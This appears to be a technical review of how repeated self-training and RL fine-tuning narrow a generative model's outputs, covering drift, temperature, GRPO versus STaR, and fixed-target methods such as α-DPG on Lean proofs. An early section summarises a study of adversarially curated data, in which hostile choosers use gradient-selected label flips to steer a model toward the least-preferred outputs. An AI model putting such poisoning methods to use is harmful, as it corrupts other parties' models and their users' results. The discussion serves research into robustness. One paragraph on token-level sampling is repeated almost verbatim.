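On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues rewarded different image classes and measured the entropy of the class shares. It was 0.03 nats with one preference, 1.10 with two equally common preferences and 1.69 with five. With two preferences split 30:70, it was only 0.04, but it would have been about 0.6 if the smaller group's class had kept close to its 30% share. Minority preferences therefore seem to survive real training less well than the theory predicts, even when they are as distinct as two image classes.

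### Choosers who want to do harm

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad picks on a rival's platform. If a share φ of the choosers follows a hostile reward with weights v, and the honest ones have weights w, the large-pool update changes the average of w by

(1−φ)·Var(w)/E[w] + φ·Cov(w, v)/E[v].

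Honest choosers always raise the average reward. Hostile choosers lower it only if their weights are negatively correlated with the honest choosers' weights, so random or unrelated picks slow progress without reversing it.

To find an effective attack, Wei and Zhang used an algorithm to select 20% of the labels in a set of pairwise preferences and reverse them. They then trained a reward model on the altered labels and used it to guide the hostile picks. They assumed that users preferred the CIFAR-10 classes in order, with rewards from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest picks and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the various attacks. An even mixture of classes scores 5.5, so the attacks canceled nearly all of the first round's gain. Over more rounds, the gradient-based attack made the model produce mostly the least preferred classes,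 while reversing random labels gave erratic results.

Adding real data moved the class proportions back toward those in the real data, but it did not restore what users wanted. Reference data limits how far selecting samples can move the model, even when the selection is honest.

### Preferences that follow the model

All of these results assume that people's tastes stay fixed while the model changes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop that assumption. They describe each response by its features and users by how much they like each feature. The reward is how well the two match. After every round, users' tastes move a little toward the average features of the model's new responses.

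If users come to like a response more as they see it more often, an initial tie no longer guarantees that both responses survive. Suppose C and D have unrelated features, users initially like them equally, and the model produces C three times as often as D. With fixed tastes, the 3:1 ratio would last forever. But because users see C more often, they come to like it slightly more, their picks make it more common still, and C eventually gets all the probability. Only responses with the same features can keep sharing the probability.

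Wei and colleagues conclude that without reference data, an early lead decides the winner, and that any response can win. But their proof covers only a very large lead. For responses with unrelated features, the proof assumes that the winner starts with more than 87.5% of the probability and that users' tastes are already close to its features. Smaller leads may well be enough, as in the example of C and D, but the theorem doesn't establish how small they can be.

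Their main experiment isn't a strong test of shifting tastes either. When users started out liking only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of a CIFAR-10 model's pictures to over 95% by round 20. When users started out liking only cats, cats came to dominate. The same classes would have dominated if tastes had stayed fixed, and tastes moved by only 1% of the remaining distance per round. Varying that rate mainly changed how quickly tastes shifted. A better test would start with users who like several classes equally and a model that produces one of them slightly more often.

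Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users converge to one outcome from any starting point. At the chooser sharpness used in their experiments, the proof applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the training data is synthetic. In the experiments, a mixture of 10% synthetic and 90% real data kept the classes nearly even for 20 rounds, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. But the mixture itself guarantees most of this result, because under exact training each class must stay between 9% and 19% whatever users prefer.

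In a more informative test with less real data, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output while users initially favored airplanes. When half the data was real and spread evenly over the classes, the four ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. Raising the real share to 80% met the target. A 33% real share also met it when an optimization method chose which classes to collect, and this cost a third less than the 80% mixture at the assumed collection costs.

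## Why equally correct answers do not keep their shares

Refitting a model exactly to its correct responses preserves the ratios among them, however many rounds the developer runs, but real training often changes those ratios. *Progress or Regress?* found that the variety of correct answers fell from round to round, and Zhao and colleagues found that PPO moved nearly all of a model's solutions into one format. The verifier gave the disappearing answers the same reward as the surviving ones, so the cause must lie in how real training differs from an exact refit.

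In the four-answer example, suppose again that only C and D are correct. Their base probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05, so C has three quarters of the total probability of correct answers.

### Drift

Suppose the filter keeps N correct responses to a prompt and the refit reproduces them perfectly. Two draws from the new model are then two random picks from the same N responses. With probability 1/N both picks land on the same response, so the draws agree. Otherwise they land on two separate responses from the old model, which differ as often as the old model's responses did. Each round therefore multiplies the chance that two draws differ by

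1 − 1/N.

For C and D, this chance starts at 37.5%. With N = 10, the cap that Singh and colleagues put on solutions per problem in ReST^EM, it falls to about 27% after three rounds, which is 73% of its starting value. With N = 100, it falls to about 36%, or 97% of its starting value.

This loss is drift, a random change that favors neither answer. D's share averages 25% over many runs, because random samples overstate it as much as they understate it, but in any single run it changes randomly from round to round. After three rounds with N = 10, D has disappeared in about a quarter of runs. If the rounds went on forever, every run would eventually have only one answer left, C in 75% of runs and D in 25%.

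Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. A population of fixed size replaces itself every generation, and each new member copies a gene from a randomly chosen parent. A variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers still spreads or dies out by chance, and this happens faster in a small population. In self-training, the kept responses are the parents and the next model's samples are their offspring. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, derive an equation of this type for training in small batches, where the random fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the batch size.

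In the genetic model, a lost variant returns only by mutation. A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so a lost answer can come back, but rarely. An answer with probability p appears at least once in K samples with probability 1 − (1−p)^K. At p = 0.001 and K = 8 that is 0.8%, so the developer would have to visit the prompt about 125 times on average to see the answer once. Every update that favors the other answers lowers p further. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call the collapse irreversible once p is far below 1/K. That is slightly too strong for a real network, because training on other prompts can revive an answer. A developer can also avoid the problem by keeping old solutions in the training data.

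Drift affects the answers to a single prompt much more than a habit that spans many prompts. RAFT keeps one response per prompt, so N = 1, and an exact refit would destroy all variety in the first round. Actual training doesn't, because a network trained briefly on one example doesn't memorize it. If 2,000 prompts each keep 10 responses and all of them involve the same choice between code and prose, N is effectively 20,000 for that choice, and a round removes 0.005% of the variety. So drift can plausibly remove one of two proofs of a particular theorem, but it can't explain why PPO moved a whole model to Python functions within one pass over the data.

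Repeating a run with new random seeds is an easy way to tell drift from systematic bias, because the winning answer varies between runs under drift but stays the same under a systematic bias.

### Stopping partway through a refit

Unfinished training is such a bias: a single gradient step of reward-weighted regression already pulled C and D apart. The same happens with a filter. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Let ρ be the total probability of a correct answer. The filtered distribution gives a correct answer a the probability p_a/ρ. The gradient of the fine-tuning objective with respect to its logit is the target probability minus the current one:

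p_a/ρ − p_a = p_a(1/ρ − 1).

For two correct answers, a gradient step therefore widens the gap between their logits by the learning rate times

(p_a − p_b)(1/ρ − 1).

The more common answer gains more. In the example, ρ = 0.2, so the second factor is 4, and a step with a learning rate of 1 widens the gap by 0.4. The ratio of C to D rises from 3:1 to 4.5:1.

If the developer keeps training on the same filtered samples, the target stays at 75% and 25%. C approaches its target first and slows down, and D then catches up. If the developer draws fresh samples after every step, the target moves with the model, and nothing restores D's lost share. The table shows the ratio of C to D in both cases, assuming unlimited samples to exclude drift.

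| Gradient steps | Same samples throughout | Fresh samples after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 24 |
| Many more | 3.0 | keeps rising, ever more slowly |

The left column shows the risk of stopping early. A model stopped after four steps has a ratio of 6.5:1, which will carry over to the next round's samples even if training restarts from the base weights.

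The pull disappears as ρ approaches 1, because wrong answers have little probability left to take. This narrowing should therefore happen mostly while a model is learning a problem. Developers who stop training early to preserve variety may stop when the pull is near its strongest. A real network has shared parameters and a more complicated optimizer, so the table shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

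### Two theories that disagree about GRPO

The same calculation helps with a recent disagreement. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, will concentrate on a single correct answer, while GRPO will preserve the ratios among correct answers, apart from drift. Lochab and colleagues, by contrast, derive a steady divergence under GRPO.

Both theories treat the model as a list of probabilities, one per answer or strategy, but they differ in how an update changes that list. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a replicator flow, an equation from evolutionary theory in which each answer's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average score. Their GRPO score is the same for every correct answer, so the ratios between their probabilities stay constant. Their STaR score is the answer's share of the correct samples, p_a/ρ,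 so the gap in log-probability between two correct answers a and b grows at the rate (p_a − p_b)/ρ.

Lochab and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on the logits. Every correct sample gets the same advantage, A⁺, but a common answer supplies more samples, so its logit rises more. With K samples and a learning rate η, the expected widening per step is

η · A⁺ · K · (p_a − p_b).

So the difference between STaR and GRPO comes from the scores used in the first paper, and it disappears when we treat the two algorithms alike. Both preserve the ratios if updates raise every correct answer's log-probability equally, and both widen them under plain gradient steps on logits. The widening is (p_a − p_b) times a factor, which is √((1−ρ)/ρ) for GRPO with large groups of samples and 1/ρ − 1 for a step on filtered samples. At ρ = 0.2 these factors are 2 and 4, so GRPO widens the ratios less per step.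 But it constantly draws fresh samples, which puts it in the right column of the table.

The STaR formula also lacks the "−1" of the softmax calculation, so it predicts that a model that never makes a mistake will keep narrowing systematically, whereas the softmax version predicts only random drift at that point. The STaR formula describes continuous small updates. Training each round to convergence on a fixed dataset instead preserves the ratio between correct answers, so the winner-takes-all theorem doesn't apply when STaR is run that way.

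A⁺ shrinks as accuracy rises, and when every sample in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Lochab and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that the divergence accelerates as the probability gap widens.

The evidence for both theories comes from toy experiments. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated 12 possible answers, eight of them correct. STaR collapsed almost at once. GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to settle mostly on one answer with batches of 16, and hadn't done so after 5,000 steps with batches of 64, as expected from drift, which slows as batches grow. One version of the STaR simulation used the same formula as the theory, so its results couldn't have contradicted the theory. Another followed the algorithm more faithfully, but it trained on one correct answer at a time, which makes drift very strong.

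Lochab and colleagues used 20 possible answers, three of them correct, and ran GRPO for 300 steps with five random seeds. When the correct answers started at a ratio of 4:2:1, the most common one won every time, and the entropy among correct answers fell to about 16% of its maximum. With a much milder imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1, the same answer still won every run, and entropy fell to 32% of its maximum. When all three started level, the model still collapsed in every run, but the winner varied: one answer won three times and the others once each. This is the seed test described earlier, and it shows both mechanisms, with chance giving one answer a lead and the gradient then enlarging it.

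I expect the second theory to describe language models better, since developers train them by taking gradient steps on parameters. Neither paper measures how the shares of competing correct strategies change as a real model trains, so the size of the effect in real models is unknown.

### Sampling at a low temperature

A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely responses even more likely before filtering. If the temperature T applied to whole responses, it would raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale. At T = 0.7 the power is 1.43. An exact refit then makes the sharpened distribution the model's distribution at temperature 1, and the next round sharpens it again. Three rounds raise the original probabilities to the power 1.43³, or 2.9. The ratio of C to D goes from 3:1 to 4.8:1, 9.4:1 and about 25:1, and D's share of the correct answers falls from 25% to 4%.

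This bias does not come from noise or unfinished training, so more samples and longer training would only make the result more exact. The setting is realistic, since Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for up to three rounds on MATH. The bias is also consistent with the less varied wording in RAFT's low-temperature runs. It can't explain the results of Lochab and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1.

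In practice, the temperature acts on one token at a time. The sampler raises the next-token probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, which can give quite different results from applying the temperature to whole answers. Suppose a model's first token picks one of two correct approaches, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The model can write up the first approach in 100 equally likely ways and the second in only one.

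Suppose a model first chooses between two correct approaches with 3:1 odds, and the first approach has 100 equally likely wordings while the second has only one. Token-level sampling at T = 0.7 raises the odds to 4.8:1. The number of wordings doesn't affect this ratio, because equally likely continuations stay equally likely. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses at the same temperature would instead favor the second approach, by about 60% to 40%, because its one wording has a probability of 0.25, while each wording of the first has a probability of only 0.0075.

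The 25:1 figure therefore applies to real sampling when one token decides between the approaches. If the decision is spread over several tokens, or if an approach can open with many different words, the bias can be weaker or even favor the other approach. Sampling training data at a temperature of 1 remedies the bias, but more responses will fail the filter.

### Narrowing on problems the model never solved

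The discussion so far has treated each prompt separately, but Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that narrowing spreads from one prompt to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on math problems. They treated each training run as one long series of attempts at each problem and compared it with the same number of attempts by the same model before GRPO training.

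At first, training solved problems faster than plain sampling from the base model, but by the end it had solved fewer of the training problems. It had also produced fewer distinct final answers, even on problems it had never solved.

When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO's advantages are zero, so the problem itself contributes no reward signal. If problems didn't affect one another, the model would keep answering unsolved ones as the base model does. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on known answers to solved problems makes the model's answers to other problems less varied, which they call a transfer of diversity degradation.

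Part of the gap could instead come from averaging over different problems, since each method leaves a different set unsolved. Fewer distinct wrong answers might also just mean fewer careless slips. But a model that had only stopped making slips shouldn't solve fewer problems than its base model with the same number of attempts, so I find their reading convincing.

One kind of bonus rewards final answers that have been rare over the whole run, and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the model has given that answer. In its simplest form, this bonus helped on the training problems but not reliably on new ones. Subtracting a constant, so that overused answers incur a penalty, improved test results more consistently. A second kind of bonus penalizes an answer for each time it recurs among the current samples. It was better at preserving pass@k for large k at the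 end of training.

Neither bonus is designed to protect variety among correct solutions. They compare final answers, and two different derivations of the same number count as one answer. The number of distinct answers in a batch of eight shows this well:

| Training | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Bonus for rare answers over the run | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Penalty for repeats in the batch | 2.28 | 5.39 |

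The penalty added variety only where the model was still searching. That helps it find a first solution, but if C and D were two proofs of the same result, the penalty would not help D keep its share.

Transfer probably happens under filtering too, because the same network answers every prompt and unsolved problems again supply no training data. About a third of the MATH training problems went unsolved in Singh and colleagues' experiments. But filtering never directly lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the higher pass@k after ReST^EM suggests that any transfer there was mild. Nobody in these studies has repeated Song and colleagues' comparison using a filter.

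### Favoring rare correct answers

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, attribute the loss of variety to two biases. The first is selection bias, which means that a rare correct answer is less likely to be sampled at all. In eight draws from the four-answer model, C appears at least once 73% of the time and D only 34%.

In their analysis, each correct answer that appears then gets the same reward, and the new model weights it by its base probability, regardless of how often it was drawn. This makes the bias systematic. If we apply a very strong reward and ignore samples with no correct answer, D's average share of the correct answers drops from 25% to about 20%. Refitting to the actual counts would keep the average at 25% and add only drift.

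Gai and colleagues' second bias, reinforcement bias, is that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it already had. Proportional gains leave the ratios between correct answers unchanged, so they don't sharpen the distribution among those answers, although Gai and colleagues say that this bias sharpens the distribution.

The remedy works whatever the cause. Differential smoothing subtracts γ·log π0(y) from the reward of a correct response, which is a bonus for being improbable. With a KL penalty of price β, the optimum gives correct responses weights proportional to

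π0(y)^(1 − γ/β).

At γ = β/2, the 3:1 ratio of C to D becomes 1.7:1. At γ = β the two are equally common, and at larger γ the originally rarer answer becomes more common. For wrong responses, the full method instead penalizes improbable ones.

In practice, Gai and colleagues add these terms to GRPO's advantages, using the current model's probabilities. Across several models and five math benchmarks, this raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points over plain GRPO. They also compared both methods with the base model, a rarer and more informative comparison. The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points.

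| Attempts | GRPO | With differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 3,072 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell below the base model only after more than 2,000 attempts. If that is typical, a user who samples a few dozen times loses little coverage from narrowing but may still see the same argument repeatedly.

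Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, adds a penalty for any departure from equal probabilities among the correct responses. The resulting gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses, except that each response's weight is moved a fraction τ of the way toward an equal share. With τ = 0.2, exact refits and unlimited samples, the split between C and D would go from 75:25 to 70:30, 66:34 and 63:37 over three rounds.

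They trained three models on 10,000 math problems with eight samples per prompt. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, but pass@1 fell by two points on the smallest model. The largest single gain over GRPO, 13 points on the AIME 2024 contest with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems out of 30. The more relevant measure here is the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions to that problem. It rose from 0.182 to 0.215 on average. This comparison doesn't include the models before training, so we can't tell how much of their original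 variety UCPO kept.

Equal shares are also an odd target for text, since a padded proof would count as much as a clean one. The training procedure partly avoids this problem because it can only reweight responses that the model wrote. But the weights depend on the inverse of each response's probability, and the probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by a factor of a billion. If the developer uses whole-response probabilities, as the formula specifies, nearly all of the equalizing weight goes to the least likely correct response in the group, which will often be the longest. Differential smoothing uses the logarithm of the probability, which makes the weights differ much less, but it also favors longer responses.

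A plain entropy bonus has a bigger problem, because it also rewards variety among wrong answers. With a bonus of size τ, the optimum gives each wrong answer e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. That is never zero, so Lochab and colleagues are wrong to state that a small enough bonus has exactly the same optimum as UCPO. The difference is negligible for a small bonus and a dozen possible answers, but with 10^5000 possible strings, the wrong ones would get most of the probability unless τ were below about 1/11,500. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best entropy coefficient improved average pass@64 by only 0.2 points over GRPO, and the worst lowered it by 1.5.

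An entropy bonus can still help on tasks whose problems have many correct solutions. Gai and colleagues counted the correct solutions per problem on four tasks. Adding a bonus lowered pass@8 by 9 points on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions, and by 6 points on math problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0 and 3.4 points on two versions of Countdown, which averaged 6.5 and 15.7 solutions. Four tasks are few, but the pattern makes sense, because extra variety helps little when a problem has only one correct solution.

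Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar combine an entropy bonus with a penalty for putting probability on correct answers that resemble each other. In their 12-answer simulation, a broad range of settings kept all three groups of correct strategies with almost no errors. The entropy bonus alone also kept all three groups, so the simulation doesn't show that the similarity penalty is necessary.

The trained remedies all ran on top of GRPO, but the parts that concern correct responses would be easy to use with filtering. Both in effect give rare correct responses more weight during fine-tuning, and a developer could weight the responses that pass the filter in the same way. The part of differential smoothing that concerns wrong responses has no counterpart in filtering, because a filter discards them. Weights also can't help an answer that is missing from the sample. With ten correct responses per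 prompt, D is missing 6% of the time when its share is 25% and 66% of the time once its share has fallen to 4%, so a developer would need to start reweighting early.

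## Holding the target fixed: matching correct proofs in Lean

Most of the methods so far aim each round at a reweighted copy of the latest model. If one round accidentally changes the ratio between two correct answers, the next round starts from the new ratio. Kruszewski and colleagues instead choose one target before training begins, which is the base model restricted to proofs that the Lean checker accepts. They compare every later model with this target, so each step can correct a distortion from the step before.

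### Two directions toward one target

Let v(y) be 1 if Lean accepts proof y and 0 otherwise. The target is p\*(y) = π0(y)v(y)/Z, where π0 is the base model and Z is its success rate. Fine-tuning on base-model samples that pass the checker minimizes the forward KL, KL(p\*‖πθ), as the first section showed. The target stays fixed as long as all samples come from the base model, but the base model produces very few accepted proofs for hard problems.

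An older family of methods, Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), minimizes the same divergence using samples from the model in training. Multiplying and dividing by πθ gives

−∇KL(p\*‖πθ) = Σ p\*(y) ∇log πθ(y) = E_πθ[ (p\*(y)/πθ(y)) ∇log πθ(y) ].

Each correct sample therefore gets a weight of p\*/πθ, which is large when the model produces that proof less often than the target does. As the model improves, more of its samples are usable.

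The reverse KL, KL(πθ‖p\*), can't serve as an objective here because it is infinite for any model that gives a wrong answer any probability, as ordinary language models always do (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*). Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty avoids this by using a softened target, π0·exp(v/β), that gives wrong answers some probability. A smaller β brings this target closer to p\* but also makes the success rate dominate the gradient.

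The softened target also depends on the problem. Dymetman calculates that aiming for 90% correct answers requires β = 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### α-DPG

The method of Kruszewski and colleagues, α-DPG, moves between the two directions by changing a number α from 0 (forward KL) toward 1 (reverse KL). It is a policy gradient in which each sample earns the pseudo-reward

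min( (p\*(y)/πθ(y))^(1−α) − 1, M ),

with M = 10 in the experiments. A wrong proof always earns −1. Suppose only C and D are correct in the four-answer example, so the target is 75% C and 25% D, and training has drifted to a model that produces C 88% of the time and D 2%.

| Answer | Model | Target | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.88 | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.0002 |
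| D | 0.02 | 0.25 | 11.5, capped at 10 | 2.54 | 0.0025 |
| A or B | 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With α = 0.999, the two correct answers receive almost the same reward and the method is nearly plain reward maximization, whereas with α = 0 the neglected answer receives a far larger reward. With α = 0 and no cap, the average update to each answer's logit is its target probability minus its current probability. The steps on fresh filtered samples in the previous section had the same form, but their target moved with the model, so they never restored D's share.

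The corrections are rare and large because D appears in only 8% of groups of four samples. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the pseudo-reward for this reason, and report that without the cap, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or less. However, before training, the ratio p\*/πθ equals 1/Z for every correct proof, so at α = 0 all correct proofs reach the cap on any problem that the base model solves less than once in 11 attempts. These proofs then earn equal rewards, which lets the more common proof increase its lead.

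The method also needs Z for each problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it from the same four samples they train on, weighting each correct one by π0/πθ. Estimating Z in advance from 128 base-model samples gave no clear advantage.

### Results on Lean proofs

The experiments trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a theorem-proving model with 7 billion parameters, on about 10,000 solvable problems from Lean Workbook, with 200 more held out for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 proofs. Most runs, including those with α-DPG, used four proofs for each of 128 problems, while direct training on pass@k and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs used 32 for each of 16. Kruszewski and colleagues then sampled 256 proofs per test problem at a temperature of 1.

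The last column gives the entropy of the premises, the known lemmas that a model's proofs cite, within each problem.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Training on pass@k directly | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
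| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

ReMax, RLOO and GPG are other policy-gradient methods. As the theory predicts, a higher α gives more accuracy in one attempt and usually less coverage in 256 attempts. With GRPO or α = 0.999, many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while some hard ones became unsolvable. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable.

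The lead in coverage is small. Each of the 200 problems counts for half a point of pass@256, so the model trained with α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the base model and two more than direct training on pass@k. The lead over GRPO at similar accuracy looks larger. At α = 0.96, the model had a pass@1 of 69.6% and still solved 86.0% of problems in 256 attempts, ten problems more than GRPO. But the neighboring settings of 0.95 and 0.97 gave 84.5% and 81.5%, so several of those ten may be due to chance.

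Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes from the divergence, not the target. The run with β = 0.1 complicates this conclusion. If the penalty worked as the formula specifies, the run's target would contain less than 0.5% wrong answers even for a problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts. Its target was therefore nearly the same as α-DPG's, but it used reverse KL, and its results are close to those for α = 0. Both models are also very far from α-DPG's target, which contains only correct answers. Some of the variety they kept may be there because training changed them so little.

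The baselines don't include fine-tuning on accepted base-model samples, which is the simplest forward-KL method. The experiment therefore can't show whether α-DPG, which is more complex, performs better.

### When the model can't represent the target

Dymetman gives a toy example in which the divergence matters a great deal. Sequences have three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The model generates each token based only on the previous one, so it can't copy the first token directly when it generates the last. It can be correct every time only if the middle token determines the first. One way to do this is to repeat the same token throughout, as in 000.

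With KL-regularized reward at β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The true target covers nine sequences, with about half its probability on the six that aren't simple repetitions. The best model by forward KL covers all nine, but its accuracy is only 39%, little better than the base model's 35%.

Collapse can come from the path of training as well as from a restricted model. Dymetman repeated the exercise with a model that could represent the target exactly, and gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β, because the steep gain in accuracy dominated the early steps. To separate the two causes in real training, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path matters as well as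 the optimum. They leave this test for future work.

### Why a fixed target stops compounding

With a graded reward, repeated exponential weighting sharpens the model every round. A penalty inside the score can stop this. The blog post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, based on the paper by Korbak and colleagues, rewrites the KL-regularized objective as an ordinary average of the modified reward

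r(y) − β·log( π(y)/π0(y) ).

RAFT's KL-penalty runs used this score to rank responses. Suppose a developer instead gives each response from the latest model π_t a weight of exp(score/η), where η is the weighting temperature for the round. An exact refit gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/η) · ( π_t(y)/π0(y) )^(−β/η).

Now write u_t for log(π_t/π0), ignoring constants that cancel when we rescale. Taking logarithms turns the update into

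u_{t+1} = (1 − β/η)·u_t + r/η.

The update leaves u unchanged only when u = r/β, so the fixed point is π0·exp(r/β), the exponential target at temperature β. Subtracting r/β from both sides gives

u_{t+1} − r/β = (1 − β/η)·(u_t − r/β).

Each round multiplies the distance from the target by 1 − β/η. The rounds converge if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires 0 < β/η < 2. When η = β the factor is zero, so a single round reaches the target.

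The table shows how far the model has tilted when β = 1. A value of 1 means the model has reached the target, and a value of 2 means the exponent on the reward is twice as large as intended.

| η | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
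| 1, without the penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

At η = 1/2, the model alternates forever between the base distribution and one twice as sharp as intended. When η is smaller, the oscillations grow. In practice, η should be at least β, which prevents overshooting. The two-penalty method of He and colleagues is the same update with β = a and η = a + b, so it always meets this condition.

The penalty also corrects unintended changes in the ratio between equally good answers. If drift or unfinished training has moved the ratio of C to D from 3:1 to 25:1, one exact round with β/η = 0.5 reduces it to about 8.7:1, and the next to 5.1:1. Filtering without the penalty would leave it at 25:1. Mixing in reference data also pulls the ratio back, though toward a different limit. All these corrections require samples of D.

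### Weighting new samples back to the base model

A developer can also hold the target fixed by correcting for the source of the samples. Suppose the responses come from π_t but the target is π0·R. Giving each one a weight of R(y)·π0(y)/π_t(y) produces, on average,

Σ π_t(y) · R(y)·( π0(y)/π_t(y) ) · log πθ(y) = Σ π0(y)R(y) log πθ(y),

which is the objective for samples from the base model. No number of rounds changes it. The benefit is that π_t may solve problems that π0 almost never solves. DPG applies this correction with a verifier as the reward.

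The variance of this correction grows quickly with the length of the response, because the ratio π0/π_t is a product of one factor per token. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a small difference between the two models. Over 500 tokens the variance of the sum is 5. If the sum is roughly normal, the effective sample size is e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the actual number, so a thousand accepted responses carry about as much information as seven. Raising the ratio to the power 1 − α reduces its variation, and at α = 0.5 the effective sample size rises to 29%. Moving α toward 1 therefore makes training more stable but weakens the correction that protects rare answers.

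The correction also can't detect missing proofs if the model has collapsed to one correct proof. Every sample in a group is then that proof, so estimating Z from those samples makes the proof's ratio p\*/πθ exactly 1, as if the model had matched the target.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) has the same limitation. It approximates forward KL within each group of samples by giving the group a target distribution based on rewards and training the model's relative probabilities to match it. The target excludes any response outside the group. The method adds this loss to GRPO's, so the model is still trained to maximize reward as well.

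### Can the target itself be narrow?

Matching a target well preserves variety only if the target is varied. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual KL-regularized target often lacks variety, for two reasons. First, the exponential turns small differences in reward into huge differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularization, scoring 0.01 higher multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Second, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model at any β.

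A proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It shows that the KL-regularized optimum gives every response some probability, and the paper concludes that the model can't collapse. The proof is correct, but nonzero probability is a very weak guarantee. At β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 below another keeps a relative weight of e^(−100), so in practice no user will see it.

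Reversing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. The objective becomes E_q[r] − β·KL(π0‖q), which puts the base model first. Setting the derivative to zero gives q(y) = β·π0(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the four answers at β = 0.1, C gets 71% and D gets 24%, which is still 3:1. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a forward-KL penalty will spread out the model's probability. DPG uses a different procedure, which minimizes the forward KL to a chosen target.

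Only part of this objection applies to the Lean experiment. The checker gives every valid proof the same reward, so the exponential can't magnify differences among them. The filtered target still inherits any narrowness in the base model's correct proofs, but it can't explain why GRPO solved fewer problems than the base model in 256 attempts. A model that matched the target would solve every problem the base model can solve, and would do so on the first attempt, so the loss must have happened in training. The objection from GX-Chen and colleagues is stronger when rewards are learned, or when someone wants several different correct answers to the same problem.

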